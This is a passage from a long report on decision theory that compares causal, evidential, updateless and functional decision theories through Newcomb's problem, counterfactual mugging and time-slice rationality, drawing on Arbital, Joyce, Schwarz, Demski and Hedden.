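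In another exchange, contributors pointed out that the time of day matters only as a rough guide to causal dependence. If the predictor makes its forecast at noon from a snapshot taken at 6am, the forecast comes after 7am but does not depend on the rewriting, so the successor takes both boxes. It also takes both if the predictor is so far away that light from the rewriting could not reach it before the forecast. Arbital's fuller description allows for this by having the successor track whether the predictor's information about it came through causal processes that started after the rewriting. That could be difficult if the predictor combines an old snapshot with recent observations. The contributors also reasoned informally and did not derive the successor from CDT.

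### The argument against CDT

Arbital uses the 7am case to argue that CDT is not the correct theory of rational choice. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. A CDT agent that expects problems like Newcomb's would stop using CDT as soon as it could. CDT therefore lacks reflective consistency, the property of recommending that the agent go on using the same theory.
2. The algorithm it would adopt treats two equally good forecasts differently because one came before 7am and the other after, which is arbitrary.
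3. Defenders of CDT therefore need one account of rational decisions and another of the algorithm that a rational agent would force on its future self. Logical decision theory covers both with one principle.
4. If other things are equal, the single principle is the better account of rationality.

Arbital compares CDT and its successor to a theory of evidence that tells people to weigh the facts, except that they should always believe Fred from accounting. It adds that logical decision theory came from people with a background in computer science, who see a program that would immediately replace itself as badly flawed.

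The rule "always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet" is simple and even reflectively consistent, because "alphabetical decision theory" comes before "causal" and "logical", but nobody thinks it is correct. In addition to coherence, Arbital therefore argues that followers of logical decision theory end up richer in a wider range of problems and need not believe anything false.

The best-known reply comes from *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) by the philosopher James Joyce, which Arbital quotes. Joyce imagines a one-boxer, Irene, asking a two-boxer, Rachel, whether she wishes she were more like Irene. Rachel can say yes, because being like Irene would have made her rich. But she is then "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Joyce argues that, given the options Rachel actually has, taking the extra $1,000 is still right.

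Joyce's reply doesn't dispute the facts in step 1, but it makes them much less important. Rachel could rewrite herself before the forecast and still think that leaving the $1,000 behind afterwards is a mistake. Besides, any theory will recommend its own replacement if someone offers enough money for it. If a billionaire pays a million dollars to everyone who starts choosing alphabetically, followers of every theory have a reason to do so, but the payment isn't evidence about how people should choose.

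A sensible requirement of reflective consistency needs exceptions. Meacham discusses a similar property, which Brian Skyrms called being self-recommending. He does not expect it of agents who will forget what they know, change their values or fail to follow the theory. Even with these exceptions, he finds that both CDT and EDT sometimes recommend other rules. Arbital also sets aside cases in which someone rewards or punishes an algorithm for what it is rather than for the choices it produces. Newcomb's predictor does not do this, because it fills the opaque box for anyone who will take only that box, whatever their reasons.

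Schwarz has a case that this exception doesn't cover. In Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again chooses between an opaque box and both boxes, but the demon who filled them tried to predict what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. The demon put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take both boxes there. Everyone sensibly takes both boxes in the new problem, so people who would one-box in the original probably get $1,000, and the others probably get $1,001,000. The problem is fair by Arbital's standard, because the payoff depends only on how the agent is disposed to behave in some situation.

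If the demon is right 99% of the time, a disposition to one-box costs $980,000 on average in Newcomb's Revenge and gains $979,000 in the original problem, so which disposition is better depends on which problem is more likely. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that problems like Newcomb's are common because people reward those they can trust, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about one another, their integrity and their reputations, which means many of these situations may not be Newcomb problems. The reader has a point about which disposition is useful, but that point depends on facts about the world, not on whether a theory is coherent.

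The charge of arbitrariness in step 2 is much stronger against the successor than against CDT. To a causal decision theorist, 7am matters only because the agent gained a power then, just as someone who gets their first phone at 7am can warn people only of dangers that come later. At 9am, the agent can no longer affect what is in the box in either the 6am or the 8am case, yet the successor leaves the $1,000 behind in one and takes it in the other. Causal decision theorists think it should take the money in both cases, and logical decision theorists think it should do so in neither. Neither side regards the successor as a theory of rational choice, so its oddity does not refute CDT.

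Arbital challenges the claim that Rachel can do nothing about her type once the forecast is over, arguing that her algorithm is working out its answer at that moment and so is settling what type she is. It borrows an example from Gary Drescher, in which a person who raises a hand today controls whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to that hand going up. This is a coherent sense of "control", but it is not a causal one, and the two sides disagree about whether it should guide choice. Arbital accepts that the argument would not persuade a pure CDT agent.

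Steps 3 and 4 assume that "What should I do?" and "What kind of agent should I make myself?" must have the same answer. Schwarz (2018) treats them as separate questions in *On Functional Decision Theory*. An engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should consider how others will treat it, and would avoid functional decision theory in a world where people punish agents that follow the theory. The engineer's choice would not show that the theory's advice was wrong.

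The engineer could also change the agent's values and leave CDT in place. Schwarz describes a prisoner who gets five years if both she and her clone confess, and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. If the prisoner cares about both sentences equally, she compares the total years served, which are two or ten if she stays silent and always ten if she confesses, so a CDT agent stays silent. This may be a good way to design cooperative agents, but it does not help the agent at 7am, which is looking for the best way to pursue the values it already has.

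Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, support a single standard for a different reason. They argue that a rational person's mental states are coherent across time, and that this favours one-boxing. They compare the requirement to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through to be effective. The comparison works well for people who can sincerely plan to one-box only if they will really do it. It is less persuasive for someone who first hears of the problem after the prediction, and so had no earlier plan to carry out.

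The argument from the 7am case shows that CDT agents have good reason to change how they will choose. Concluding that CDT is incorrect also requires assuming that rational agents should approve of their own way of choosing, at least when nobody is rewarding or punishing algorithms as such. That assumption is attractive, but Joyce replies by denying it.

### Two choices and one forecast

The defence of CDT now rests on the idea that agents should do the best they can with what they control at the moment. Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) tests this idea with a case called Newcomb Insurance. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2021) examines the case in detail. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one box and nothing otherwise. After choosing but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was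 right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

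When a CDT agent bets, it is almost certain the forecast was right, and bets accordingly. It can foresee this, so its choice of boxes is a choice between the first and third plans. But the fourth plan is $50 better than the first whatever the forecast was, and the second is $50 better than the third.

The usual argument for two-boxing is that nobody should choose an act if they know that a particular alternative would leave them better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. Since CDT violates the principle for sequences, he concludes that defenders of CDT have no good reason to rely on the principle for single acts.

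Schwarz replies that an agent directly controls only its present choice, and should treat its later choices as it would another person's. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would each be better off if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Similarly, an agent choosing its boxes cannot also choose how it will bet. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, the agent takes one box and later bets that the forecast was right.

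CDT would give different advice if the agent had to make both choices at once. Suppose the agent could also decide how many boxes to take by tossing a coin that the predictor cannot foresee. The best combined plan would be to toss the coin and bet that the forecast was wrong. The agent learns nothing relevant between the two choices, and the predictor makes its forecast before either of them. A gap in time between the choices can therefore change what CDT recommends even when the agent's information and values stay the same.

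Schwarz's point about control explains this gap, but anyone who thinks a person's choices over time should form a single plan will find the gap hard to accept. Still, it does not make the agent poorer. An agent that makes the choices separately and follows Schwarz's advice will probably get $125, while one that follows the supposedly better fourth plan will probably lose $25.

### Applying the three properties to CDT

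Halevy defined stationarity, time invariance and time consistency for dated payments, but the work on Newcomb's problem discussed here does not use his definitions. The analysis below, which applies them to decision theories, is original to this report.

For versions of Newcomb's problem in which the choice comes two hours after the scan, one can ask at any evaluation date which choice the agent would like to ensure. The table gives the counterparts of Halevy's Near, Far and Later judgments for an agent that follows CDT throughout, for CDT's successor just after the rewriting at 7am, and for an agent that follows logical decision theory.

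| Judgment | Evaluation | Scan and choice | CDT | CDT's successor | Logical decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 7am | 6am and 8am | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Far | 7am | 9am and 11am | One box | One box | One box |
| Later | 10am | 9am and 11am | Both boxes | One box | One box |

CDT gives the same verdict for Near and Later. It is an invariant rule that, at any given time, takes into account the forecasts the agent can still influence and treats the others as settled. It fails the counterpart of stationarity, because moving the scan and the choice three hours later changes its verdict at 7am. It also fails the counterpart of time consistency, because its verdict on the 11am choice changes between 7am and 10am. A hyperbolic discounter's preferences are likewise invariant but neither stationary nor time-consistent.

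The successor is time-consistent because its cutoff stays at 7am however late it gets. But it is not time-invariant, because after a scan an hour earlier, it wants to two-box just after 7am but one-boxes at 10am. The agent who always counts days from 1 June follows the same pattern.

Two CDT agents that rewrite themselves at different times illustrate the loss of invariance. Suppose one does so at 7am and the other at 10am, and the predictor scans both at 9am. At 11am they have the same values and options, and neither can affect what is in its opaque box. But on average the first takes one box and gets $990,000, while the second takes both and gets $11,000.

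Logical decision theory has all three properties in the table if it gives the verdicts its defenders intend. They do not yet have a general method for working out what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Schwarz doubts that anyone has a good account of this, because it means reasoning from a mathematical falsehood.

Halevy's result that any two of the properties imply the third also holds here, because its proof only compares three verdicts. A theory that is both invariant and time-consistent must therefore treat scans before and after the evaluation date alike, which CDT does not. Such a theory can still recommend two-boxing. An agent that always takes both boxes, and never binds itself to do otherwise, has all three properties and usually leaves with $1,000.

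The analogy is looser in other respects, because Halevy's payments all lie in the future, while the scan in the Near judgment has already happened. If every scan were in the future, CDT would recommend one-boxing in all these cases and would have all three properties. Its verdict changes only when the scan moves from the future to the past, so CDT is more like future-bias than impatience. In Podgorski's terms, CDT's line is centred on the present, while the successor's line at 7am is uncentred, like Garfield's dislike of Monday pains.

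The options also change over time, whereas Halevy's do not. A payment of $100 on 1 June is the same whether the agent evaluates it in March or in May. But ensuring at 7am that one takes one box at 11am influences the forecast, while ensuring it at 10am does not. The CDT agent always prefers more money, and changes its verdict only because the same act has different effects at different times. Defenders of CDT can therefore say that the agent, unlike the hyperbolic discounter, never reverses a preference between outcomes.

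The clock times stand in for causal connections. One can describe the successor without mentioning 7am, as an agent that one-boxes whenever its rewriting influenced the forecast, and this description applies at every date. But it still gives one event in the agent's past special authority, which conflicts with the third claim about time invariance in the first section.

EDT also recommends one-boxing in every row of the table, so it has all three properties in these cases. But its recommendation changes over time if both boxes are transparent. Before looking, a follower of EDT would want to ensure that it takes one box, because people who do so tend to find the million. After seeing the million, it takes both boxes, because leaving the $1,000 behind would give it no new evidence that the million is there. CDT's recommendations depend on what the agent can still cause, while EDT's depend on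 what the agent has already seen. An agent could remove this dependence on observation as well by choosing its whole policy before it observes anything.

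## Choosing policies from one fixed standpoint, 2009 to 2026

An agent that follows logical decision theory favors the same choice in Newcomb's problem before and after the scan. It can still abandon a plan if it learns that the outcome that made the plan worthwhile is no longer possible.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gave the standard example. Omega, an honest and perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

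Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After the toss, paying just loses $100. Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the deal after the toss, so it could not commit to paying in advance, and it will never meet Omega again. The coin is also deterministic, so there is practically no parallel world in which another version of the agent receives the $10,000.

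An agent that follows timeless decision theory refuses to pay. It treats Omega's prediction as another output of its own algorithm, but it first updates its beliefs on having seen tails. It therefore gives heads a probability of zero, so the $10,000 adds nothing to the expected value of paying. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a published chat between researchers and philosophers, Abram Demski concludes that evaluating whole policies does not make an agent pay unless it also evaluates them without updating.

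Suppose Omega scans the agent, then tosses the coin, then announces the result. The table shows which policy the agent would like to ensure at each point if it gives no weight to being part of Omega's simulation.

| When the agent judges | CDT | EDT | Timeless | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the scan, before the announcement | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Pay |
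| After hearing "tails" | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Expected utility maximizers kept to their plans in the Allais trees because the branch they did not reach added the same amount to every plan. In Nesov's case, what the agent gets on heads depends on what it would do on tails, so the heads branch does not add the same amount to every plan.

A LessWrong contributor has proposed a symmetric version that makes refusing look worse. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always refuses gets nothing, while one that always pays is certain to gain $9,900. Causal decision theorists can give the same answer to this as to Newcomb's problem. In Nesov's original, though, an agent that pays on tails ends up poorer than one that refuses, so the case for paying has to rest on money the agent could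 have had if the coin had landed heads.

### Wei Dai's proposal

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent choose without updating on its observations. Dai treats the agent as a program whose input contains all its memories and sensory data, and the world as a larger program that runs the agent's program, perhaps in several places. The agent's program returns the same output wherever the world runs it on the same input, including inside a predictor. The agent assigns a probability to each program that the world might be. It then picks the output with the highest expected utility across all of them, and never rules one out because of what it observes. People now call this updateless decision theory, or UDT.

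Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give the rule as a formula. On observing o, the agent chooses the action a that maximizes

Eₚ(u | the agent does a when it observes o),

where u is utility and the expectation uses p, the agent's prior, meaning its probabilities before any observation. A follower of EDT would also condition on having observed o. In UDT, the observation only identifies which choice the agent is making.

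Applied to counterfactual mugging, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The prior assigns heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each.
2. The agent considers answering "pay" to the input "the coin landed tails and Omega wants $100".
3. In the tails world, this answer costs $100.
4. In the heads world, Omega works out the answer to the same input, finds that it is "pay", and hands over $10,000.
5. Answering "pay" is therefore worth $4,950, and answering "refuse" is worth $0.

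An agent that calculates this expected value before the toss uses the same probabilities and payoffs as one that calculates it after hearing "tails", so both get $4,950 and both pay.

An updateless agent can still use evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent watches someone draw balls from an urn that holds five red and five white. Before each draw, it states the probability of red, and it is scored on accuracy. Under the best policy, it states 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, just as an agent that updated would. This is because the expected utility of a choice is a sum over all the observations the agent might have made. If a choice affects only the cases in which the agent makes a particular observation, the terms for the other observations are the same for every option, and dropping them leaves the ordinary updated calculation. The two ways of choosing differ only when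 a choice made after one observation affects what happens in cases where the agent observes something else.

Dai found a flaw in this first version the following year. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to press again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If the agent thinks its other press is red with probability q, red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q). It presses red whenever q is above 2/3, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10.

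Dai's remedy was to choose all the answers together. A policy π assigns an action to every possible observation, and Π is the set of all policies. The agent finds

π* = the π in Π that maximizes Eₚ(u | the agent's policy is π),

and on observing o it does whatever π* assigns to o. With the buttons, it compares "green twice" with the three other policies and gets $10.

This resembles resolute choice, but a resolute agent carries out a plan it actually made. Nesov's agent never made one, so UDT has it carry out the plan it would have made.

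### Functional decision theory in asymmetric games

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a post on LessWrong, finds the same flaw in functional decision theory. Someone clones an agent and then tells one copy that it is a guard and the other that it is an inmate. They play a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, the inmate's first:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
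| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

In the main formulas that Yudkowsky and Soares published for functional decision theory, the agent imagines changing the theory's output for its own observations only. The guard has observed "I am the guard", which the inmate has not, so the guard treats the inmate's choice as independent of its own. Defecting is then better for the guard whatever the inmate does. The inmate reasons the same way, so both defect and get −1 and 0, when they could have cooperated and got 3 and 4. Before learning its role, the agent would expect 3.5 from a policy of cooperating in both roles and −0.5 from following functional decision theory, so it would want to stop following the theory. The theory's defenders make the same complaint about CDT.

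A reader replied that, in a footnote to the paper on functional decision theory, its authors say they prefer a version that chooses policies. That version cooperates, and the post's author accepted the correction. The objection still shows that anyone who wants reflective consistency has to choose policies.

A comment on another post, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, suggests that even the simpler version may still work when the players differ in some ways. If one twin is in a red room and the other in a blue one, any reasoning that leads the first to cooperate will also lead the second to cooperate once "red" and "blue" are swapped throughout. The guard and the inmate are nearly as alike, since the guard's payoffs are the inmate's plus one. But this reply depends on the agent noticing the similarity, which an agent that chooses a policy for both roles doesn't need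 to do.

### Trust in later selves

*Understanding Trust* formalizes reflective consistency so that it can be proved. An agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity. Demski and colleagues treat this trust as a condition of rationality, and are also interested in whether AI systems that can rewrite themselves would keep their safeguards.

Their simplest theorem is about the version of UDT that chooses whole policies. They assume that the environment is fair, meaning that an agent's expected utility depends only on how it effectively behaves. For every policy that involves rewriting itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. The two are equally good because the environment is fair, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

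Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice in advance, leaving no later self to trust. They prove a similar result for Dai's first version, in which the agent knows that its later choices will follow the same rule but need not know what they will be. The proof requires the much stronger assumptions that each rewrite may change the response to only one observation, and that the agent values its later choice as highly as if it already knew what the choice was. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

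These theorems show that UDT can meet the condition, which rebuts the objection that no theory could. They do not settle whether a correct theory must meet it, and Joyce would deny that it must. The proofs also assume that the agent has the same prior at every moment, and much of the case for UDT depends on that prior being a good one.

### Whether the prior is a privileged date

UDT is time-consistent and its formula contains no date, but someone has to choose its prior. An early post, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), asked where the 0.5 in Nesov's calculation comes from. The agent heard about the coin only after it had landed, so the agent may never have thought heads and tails equally likely. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) points out that, in practice, people who apply UDT to a story construct a suitable prior from the story.

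Suppose one engineer finishes an agent on Monday and gives it a prior of 1/2 that Tuesday's coin toss will land tails. Another engineer finishes an agent on Wednesday, after hearing that the coin landed tails, and builds that result into its prior. On Thursday, Omega asks both agents for $100. They now have the same evidence, values and options, but the older agent pays and the younger one refuses. Like the two CDT agents that rewrote themselves at 7am and 10am, they follow the same theory but choose differently.

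The date of construction does not by itself decide whether an agent pays. If the second engineer had left the result out of the prior and let the agent discover it, that agent would pay too. But an engineer who already knows the result was tails expects a paying agent to lose $100, and so has no reason to build one. Dai considered a rule that does make the date decisive: "do what my creator would want me to do". An agent following it pays because paying looked best when its creator wrote the code.

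One way to avoid favouring any such day is to use a prior that contains no evidence, like that of Chris_Leong's imaginary agent at the start of time. Such a prior must give weight to strange possibilities. In Demski's example, it gives a 50% chance to Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for not being updateless. Suppose the lizards pay $10,000 to anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. Paying Omega is then worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and refusing is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. The agent therefore refuses, however much evidence it later collects that it lives on Earth.

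A defender can say that UDT gives up gains in the actual world only when the prior provides a reason to. Demski replies that such a reason is good only if the prior is good. This seems right, and it moves most of the difficulty from the decision rule to the choice of prior.

If the prior is good, the charge of favouring a date is much weaker. Demski and colleagues show this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely and the agent watches some practice tosses first. With Nesov's stakes, an agent judging by the practice tosses should pay if the chance of tails is below 100/101, or about 99%. After 500 practice tosses that all land tails, the chance of another tails is 501/502, or about 99.8%. The best policy is to refuse if Omega bases its decision on what the agent would do after exactly those tosses, but to pay regardless of the tosses seen if Omega averages over all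 the practice tosses the agent might have seen. So how much the agent should act on its evidence depends on how Omega makes its prediction, not on any date.

Another of Demski's cases tests how long anyone would stand by the prior. Omega comes back every week, asks for another $100, and explains that it is still using the original toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid. The calculation is the same every week, so an updateless agent pays forever, handing over about $52,000 in the first ten years. Most people would want to stop at some point. But it is hard to say why the hundredth payment should be a mistake if the first was not, so their reluctance may really be doubt about the first.

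Demski also describes an agent that applies UDT with a prior that eventually takes in every fact the agent has learned. A simple version would judge each choice by the beliefs it held ten years earlier. This agent has no special date, since it always looks back ten years. But it pays Omega for ten years and then stops, although until then it wanted its later selves to keep paying. Like the agent with a sliding horizon, it is invariant but not time-consistent.

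Agents may also think of possibilities that their prior left out. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin 2023) illustrates this with a game of Chicken in which a predictor foresees how Alice will respond and then moves first. If Alice always dares, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0. But the predictor dares, and Alice realizes that it might be a crazy one that dares no matter what. Against a crazy predictor, she gets −10 if she dares and −1 if she swerves. Her best policy is to swerve if she would have given crazy predictors a prior probability above 1/10.

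Macé and colleagues recommend that Alice go back to "time 0", work out the prior she should have had, and follow the policy it supports. A normal predictor can exploit this by daring solely to make her think of crazy predictors. She could prevent that by ignoring new ideas that others might exploit, but then she would crash into a predictor that really is crazy. Macé and colleagues think being exploitable is the lesser problem. Their agent still judges from time 0, but the prior it uses there depends on ideas it has had since.

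### Facts of logic

Omega could replace the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of π is odd. An agent that has not calculated the digit may treat it like a coin toss. An engineer can keep the result of a toss out of an agent's prior, but the agent might calculate the digit while choosing its policy. If it does, and the result is the one for which Omega asks for payment, refusing will look best even from the agent's own starting point.

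Scott Garrabrant, who has worked with Demski on these problems, suggested limiting how much the agent may compute before it fixes its policy. Within this limit, the agent chooses a rule for how to act depending on the results of harder calculations, then follows that rule once it has more computing power. The starting point is then an amount of computation instead of a date. Garrabrant noted that this amounts to a limited agent choosing its own successor, much as the CDT agent did at 7am.

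Dai objected that no limit on the agent's computation seems right. If the limit is too low, the agent's probabilities for mathematical claims may be so unreliable that it commits to a terrible policy. If it is too high, the agent loses when it bargains with others. In Chicken, for example, an agent has reason to swerve if it computes far enough to learn that its opponent has already committed to daring. If it had committed to daring before learning this, others might have yielded to it. Engineers would therefore have an incentive to let their agents think less than their rivals' agents do, even though this would make all the agents' policies worse. Garrabrant hoped to prove that the agent does well on sufficiently distant problems if the limit is high enough, but agreed that this would not solve Dai's problem.

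Researchers have not yet found a satisfactory formal version of updatelessness. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent that was updateless about which logical theory held but not about the results of computations. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them over time. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, so the agent has little reason to be bound by what it would have committed to at the beginning. They want an agent that acts as if it had updated whenever this is advantageous, but have so far only conjectured what that would take.

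### Doubts about being updateless

Some of the people who developed these ideas have become less sure of them. In the 2021 exchange, Demski said it was reasonable to think updatelessness was doomed and to look for another reason to pay Omega. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* grants that an agent should be updateless if it only wants the best expected result according to its prior. But Soto expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate with one another.

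Dai, too, is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track, partly because of values that refer to oneself. A selfish person who is about to be copied may care equally about both future copies, but afterwards each copy cares only about itself. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that agents have no such values, but people seem to have them.

Another worry is that CDT agents can do better than updateless agents in a mixed population. Suppose 90% of agents are updateless and 10% follow CDT, nobody can tell which are which, and random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. The updateless agents do best by cooperating, and average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so they have no reason to rewrite themselves as updateless. One reply is that anyone gains from being mistaken for a cooperator, which has little to do with decision theory.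 That explains the result, but it also means that one cannot defend UDT by saying that every CDT agent would want to adopt it.

A post from July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, suggests that UDT has always been the study of a single promise, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand, rather than a theory of rational choice. Someone who makes this promise pays Omega out of loyalty to their past self, and can agree with CDT that paying is irrational. The post says the closest academic view is Meacham's, that one should do what one would have bound oneself to do. Its author thinks the reframing gets much right but ultimately fails, because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions.

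In principle, a promise also does nothing about predictions made from a scan taken before it, which was the problem with CDT's successor. According to the post, nobody has predicted people's earlier selves closely enough for this to matter.

The same post shows how much a person might have to give up to keep the promise, using a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right box will cover the living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if it predicted that the person would take the right box on seeing a bomb in the left. The person sees a bomb. From the earlier standpoint, a policy of taking the left box even then carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking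 the right box makes hours of cleaning almost certain. UDT implies that anyone who would accept that tiny risk to avoid the cleaning should now take the left box, even though the bomb will kill them.

Defenders say that hardly anyone with this policy ever sees a bomb. Critics, including Schwarz, reply that the person in this case does see one, and that taking the box is insane. The same reasoning applies in counterfactual mugging, where the loss is only $100. Someone who would pay Omega but take the glitter therefore has to explain why an earlier standpoint should decide one case and not the other.

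## The view that each moment is judged on its own, 2015 to 2026

A person can turn down both the bomb and Omega by holding that earlier standpoints have no authority. The philosopher Brian Hedden gave this position its best-known defence in 2015. He calls it time-slice rationality, after the philosophical term for a person at a single moment. On this view, someone's earlier and later selves are related much as different people are, at least when we ask what it is rational for each to think or do.

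Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* begins with a physicist, Fickle Frank, who favours four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but a dozen physicists at a conference who hold a dozen views on the same question seem perfectly reasonable. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. If the physicists all had the same evidence, they too ought to agree. He therefore doesn't think the contrast shows that people must agree with themselves over time in a way that they need not agree with others.

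Hedden's view consists of two claims. According to Synchronicity, what a person ought to believe at one time does not directly depend on what they believe at other times. Past beliefs can still matter indirectly, for example by leaving memories. According to Impartiality, a person should treat information about their own beliefs at other times the same way as information about other people's beliefs.

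Sarah Moss defended a closely related view in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* (2015). On her account, which beliefs and actions are rational for someone at a time depends only on their mental states at that time. Whether the person is rational overall then depends on how rational they are at each moment.

### Copies and lost memories

One of Hedden's arguments comes from puzzles about personal identity. In his example, a teletransporter scans and destroys the body of a woman called Pre, then creates two exact copies, Lefty and Righty. Philosophers disagree about whether Lefty, Righty, both or neither is the same person as Pre. Hedden argues that if Lefty then learns something new, we can work out what she should believe from her evidence alone, without settling that disagreement.

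The standard rule for learning from evidence, conditionalization, does not allow this. It requires that

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E),

where P₀ gives a person's degrees of belief before learning E, and P₁ gives those they have afterwards. If Lefty is Pre, the rule ties her new beliefs to Pre's old ones. If she is someone else, the rule lets her start from any reasonable beliefs. One could replace identity with psychological continuity, but continuity comes in degrees, and Hedden sees no reason why being continuous with someone should count as evidence about quantum mechanics or anything else.

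Hedden's paper is about belief, but the same puzzle affects McClennen's resolute choice. If Pre resolved to take one box and Lefty now faces the boxes, Lefty, as a resolute chooser, has to know whether the resolution was Lefty's own. An updateless agent avoids the problem because its decision theory applies to whatever runs a certain computation, and both copies run it.

The other argument appeals to internalism, the view that rationality depends on a person's own perspective. Hedden takes that perspective to consist of the person's present mental states. He borrows a case from Arntzenius in which a coin toss decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. On arrival, anyone who came by sea has that memory replaced with a false memory of the mountains. A traveller who takes the mountain road is certain of this on the way. Once inside, they should be only 50%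 confident that they came by the mountains, because they would seem to remember mountains either way. Conditionalization requires them to stay certain, since they learned nothing new about the route on arrival. The same problem arises with ordinary forgetting, since someone who no longer remembers today's breakfast should not still be sure it was cereal.

Hedden also rejects Reflection, a principle from Bas van Fraassen. If someone expects to believe something later, Reflection requires them to believe it now. This is sensible for a patient who knows that the test results in a sealed envelope will make them optimistic, but not for someone who expects to get drunk tonight and then think they can drive. One can add exceptions for future selves who are irrational or have lost evidence, but Hedden thinks the principle is still too narrow, because people should also defer to past selves who remember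 more and to weather forecasters who know more. He replaces it with a general rule of deferring to experts.

A well-known argument for Conditionalization and Reflection is that anyone who violates them will accept a series of bets, each fair by their beliefs at the time, that is certain to lose money, much as in the money pumps of earlier sections. Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between two selves. Each self does better by its own beliefs if it accepts its bets, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither had accepted. When two prisoners both defect, we do not conclude that either has made a mistake. Hedden says the betting argument begs the question against him, because it assumes that a loss spread over one person's life must be someone's fault. He is right, but his comparison will persuade only people who already think of a person's moments as separate parties.

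### Why beliefs stay stable anyway

If rationality requires nothing across time, it is not obvious what Frank has done wrong. Hedden answers that any body of evidence supports exactly one state of belief. In the simplest version, there is one rational prior P for everyone, and a person with total evidence E should believe H to degree P(H | E).

This rule uses only present evidence, but it produces steady beliefs. Suppose someone has evidence E₁ today and also learns E₂ tomorrow. Their beliefs should be P(· | E₁) today and P(· | E₁ and E₂) tomorrow, which is what conditionalizing today's beliefs on E₂ would give. Hedden's rule differs from conditionalization only if the person loses evidence, as in Shangri-La, where Hedden's rule gives the better answer.

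The single prior is hard to accept because nobody has found principles that pick it out, and because jurors who have heard the same evidence often seem to disagree reasonably. Hedden replies that jurors bring different background knowledge, and that people can fall short of an ideal without being foolish. He also allows that the evidence may support a whole set of probabilities instead of a precise one. To those who still think that several states of belief are reasonable, he suggests that being disposed to switch between them is irrational. This would make Frank's disposition irrational, but not a single change of mind. Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, argues that the most promising attempts to replace rules across time with rules for single moments do not succeed.

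Preferences have no comparable source of stability, since few people think that a person's evidence determines what they should want. A hyperbolic discounter who abandons a plan has the same impatience every day. A time-slice theorist can criticize that impatience directly, as Parfit did, but cannot object to the change of plan as such.

### Invariance without agreement

Time-slice rationality supports one kind of time invariance. If what is rational depends only on the agent's present mental states, then an agent in the same mental state on two dates should reach the same verdict on both. A rule that switched in 2030 without the agent's having any idea of the date would break this requirement. (A rule that switched when the agent came to believe that it was 2030 would not.)

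The view does not require verdicts reached at different moments to agree. CDT can recommend paying to become a one-boxer before the scan and taking both boxes afterwards. A time-slice theorist regards these as correct answers to different questions, both given by the same rule.

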